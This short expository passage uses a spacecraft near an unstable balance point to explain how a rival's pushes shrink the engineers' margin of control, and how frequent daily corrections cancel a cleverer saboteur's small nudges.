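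Rivals can steer events too. If a rival can push the spacecraft 3 km a day away from the balance point, thrusters that move it 5 km a day provide a net push of only 2 km a day back towards it. The engineers then lose control if the craft is more than 2 km from the balance point after a correction, compared with 5 km without a rival.

But rivals who make frequent corrections are also hard to manipulate with small pushes. Suppose a saboteur's advisor calculates that moving the spacecraft by one metre will carry it more than 10 km off course in two weeks. If the engineers correct its position every day, they will cancel the effect without noticing the push, even if they are less clever than the advisor.
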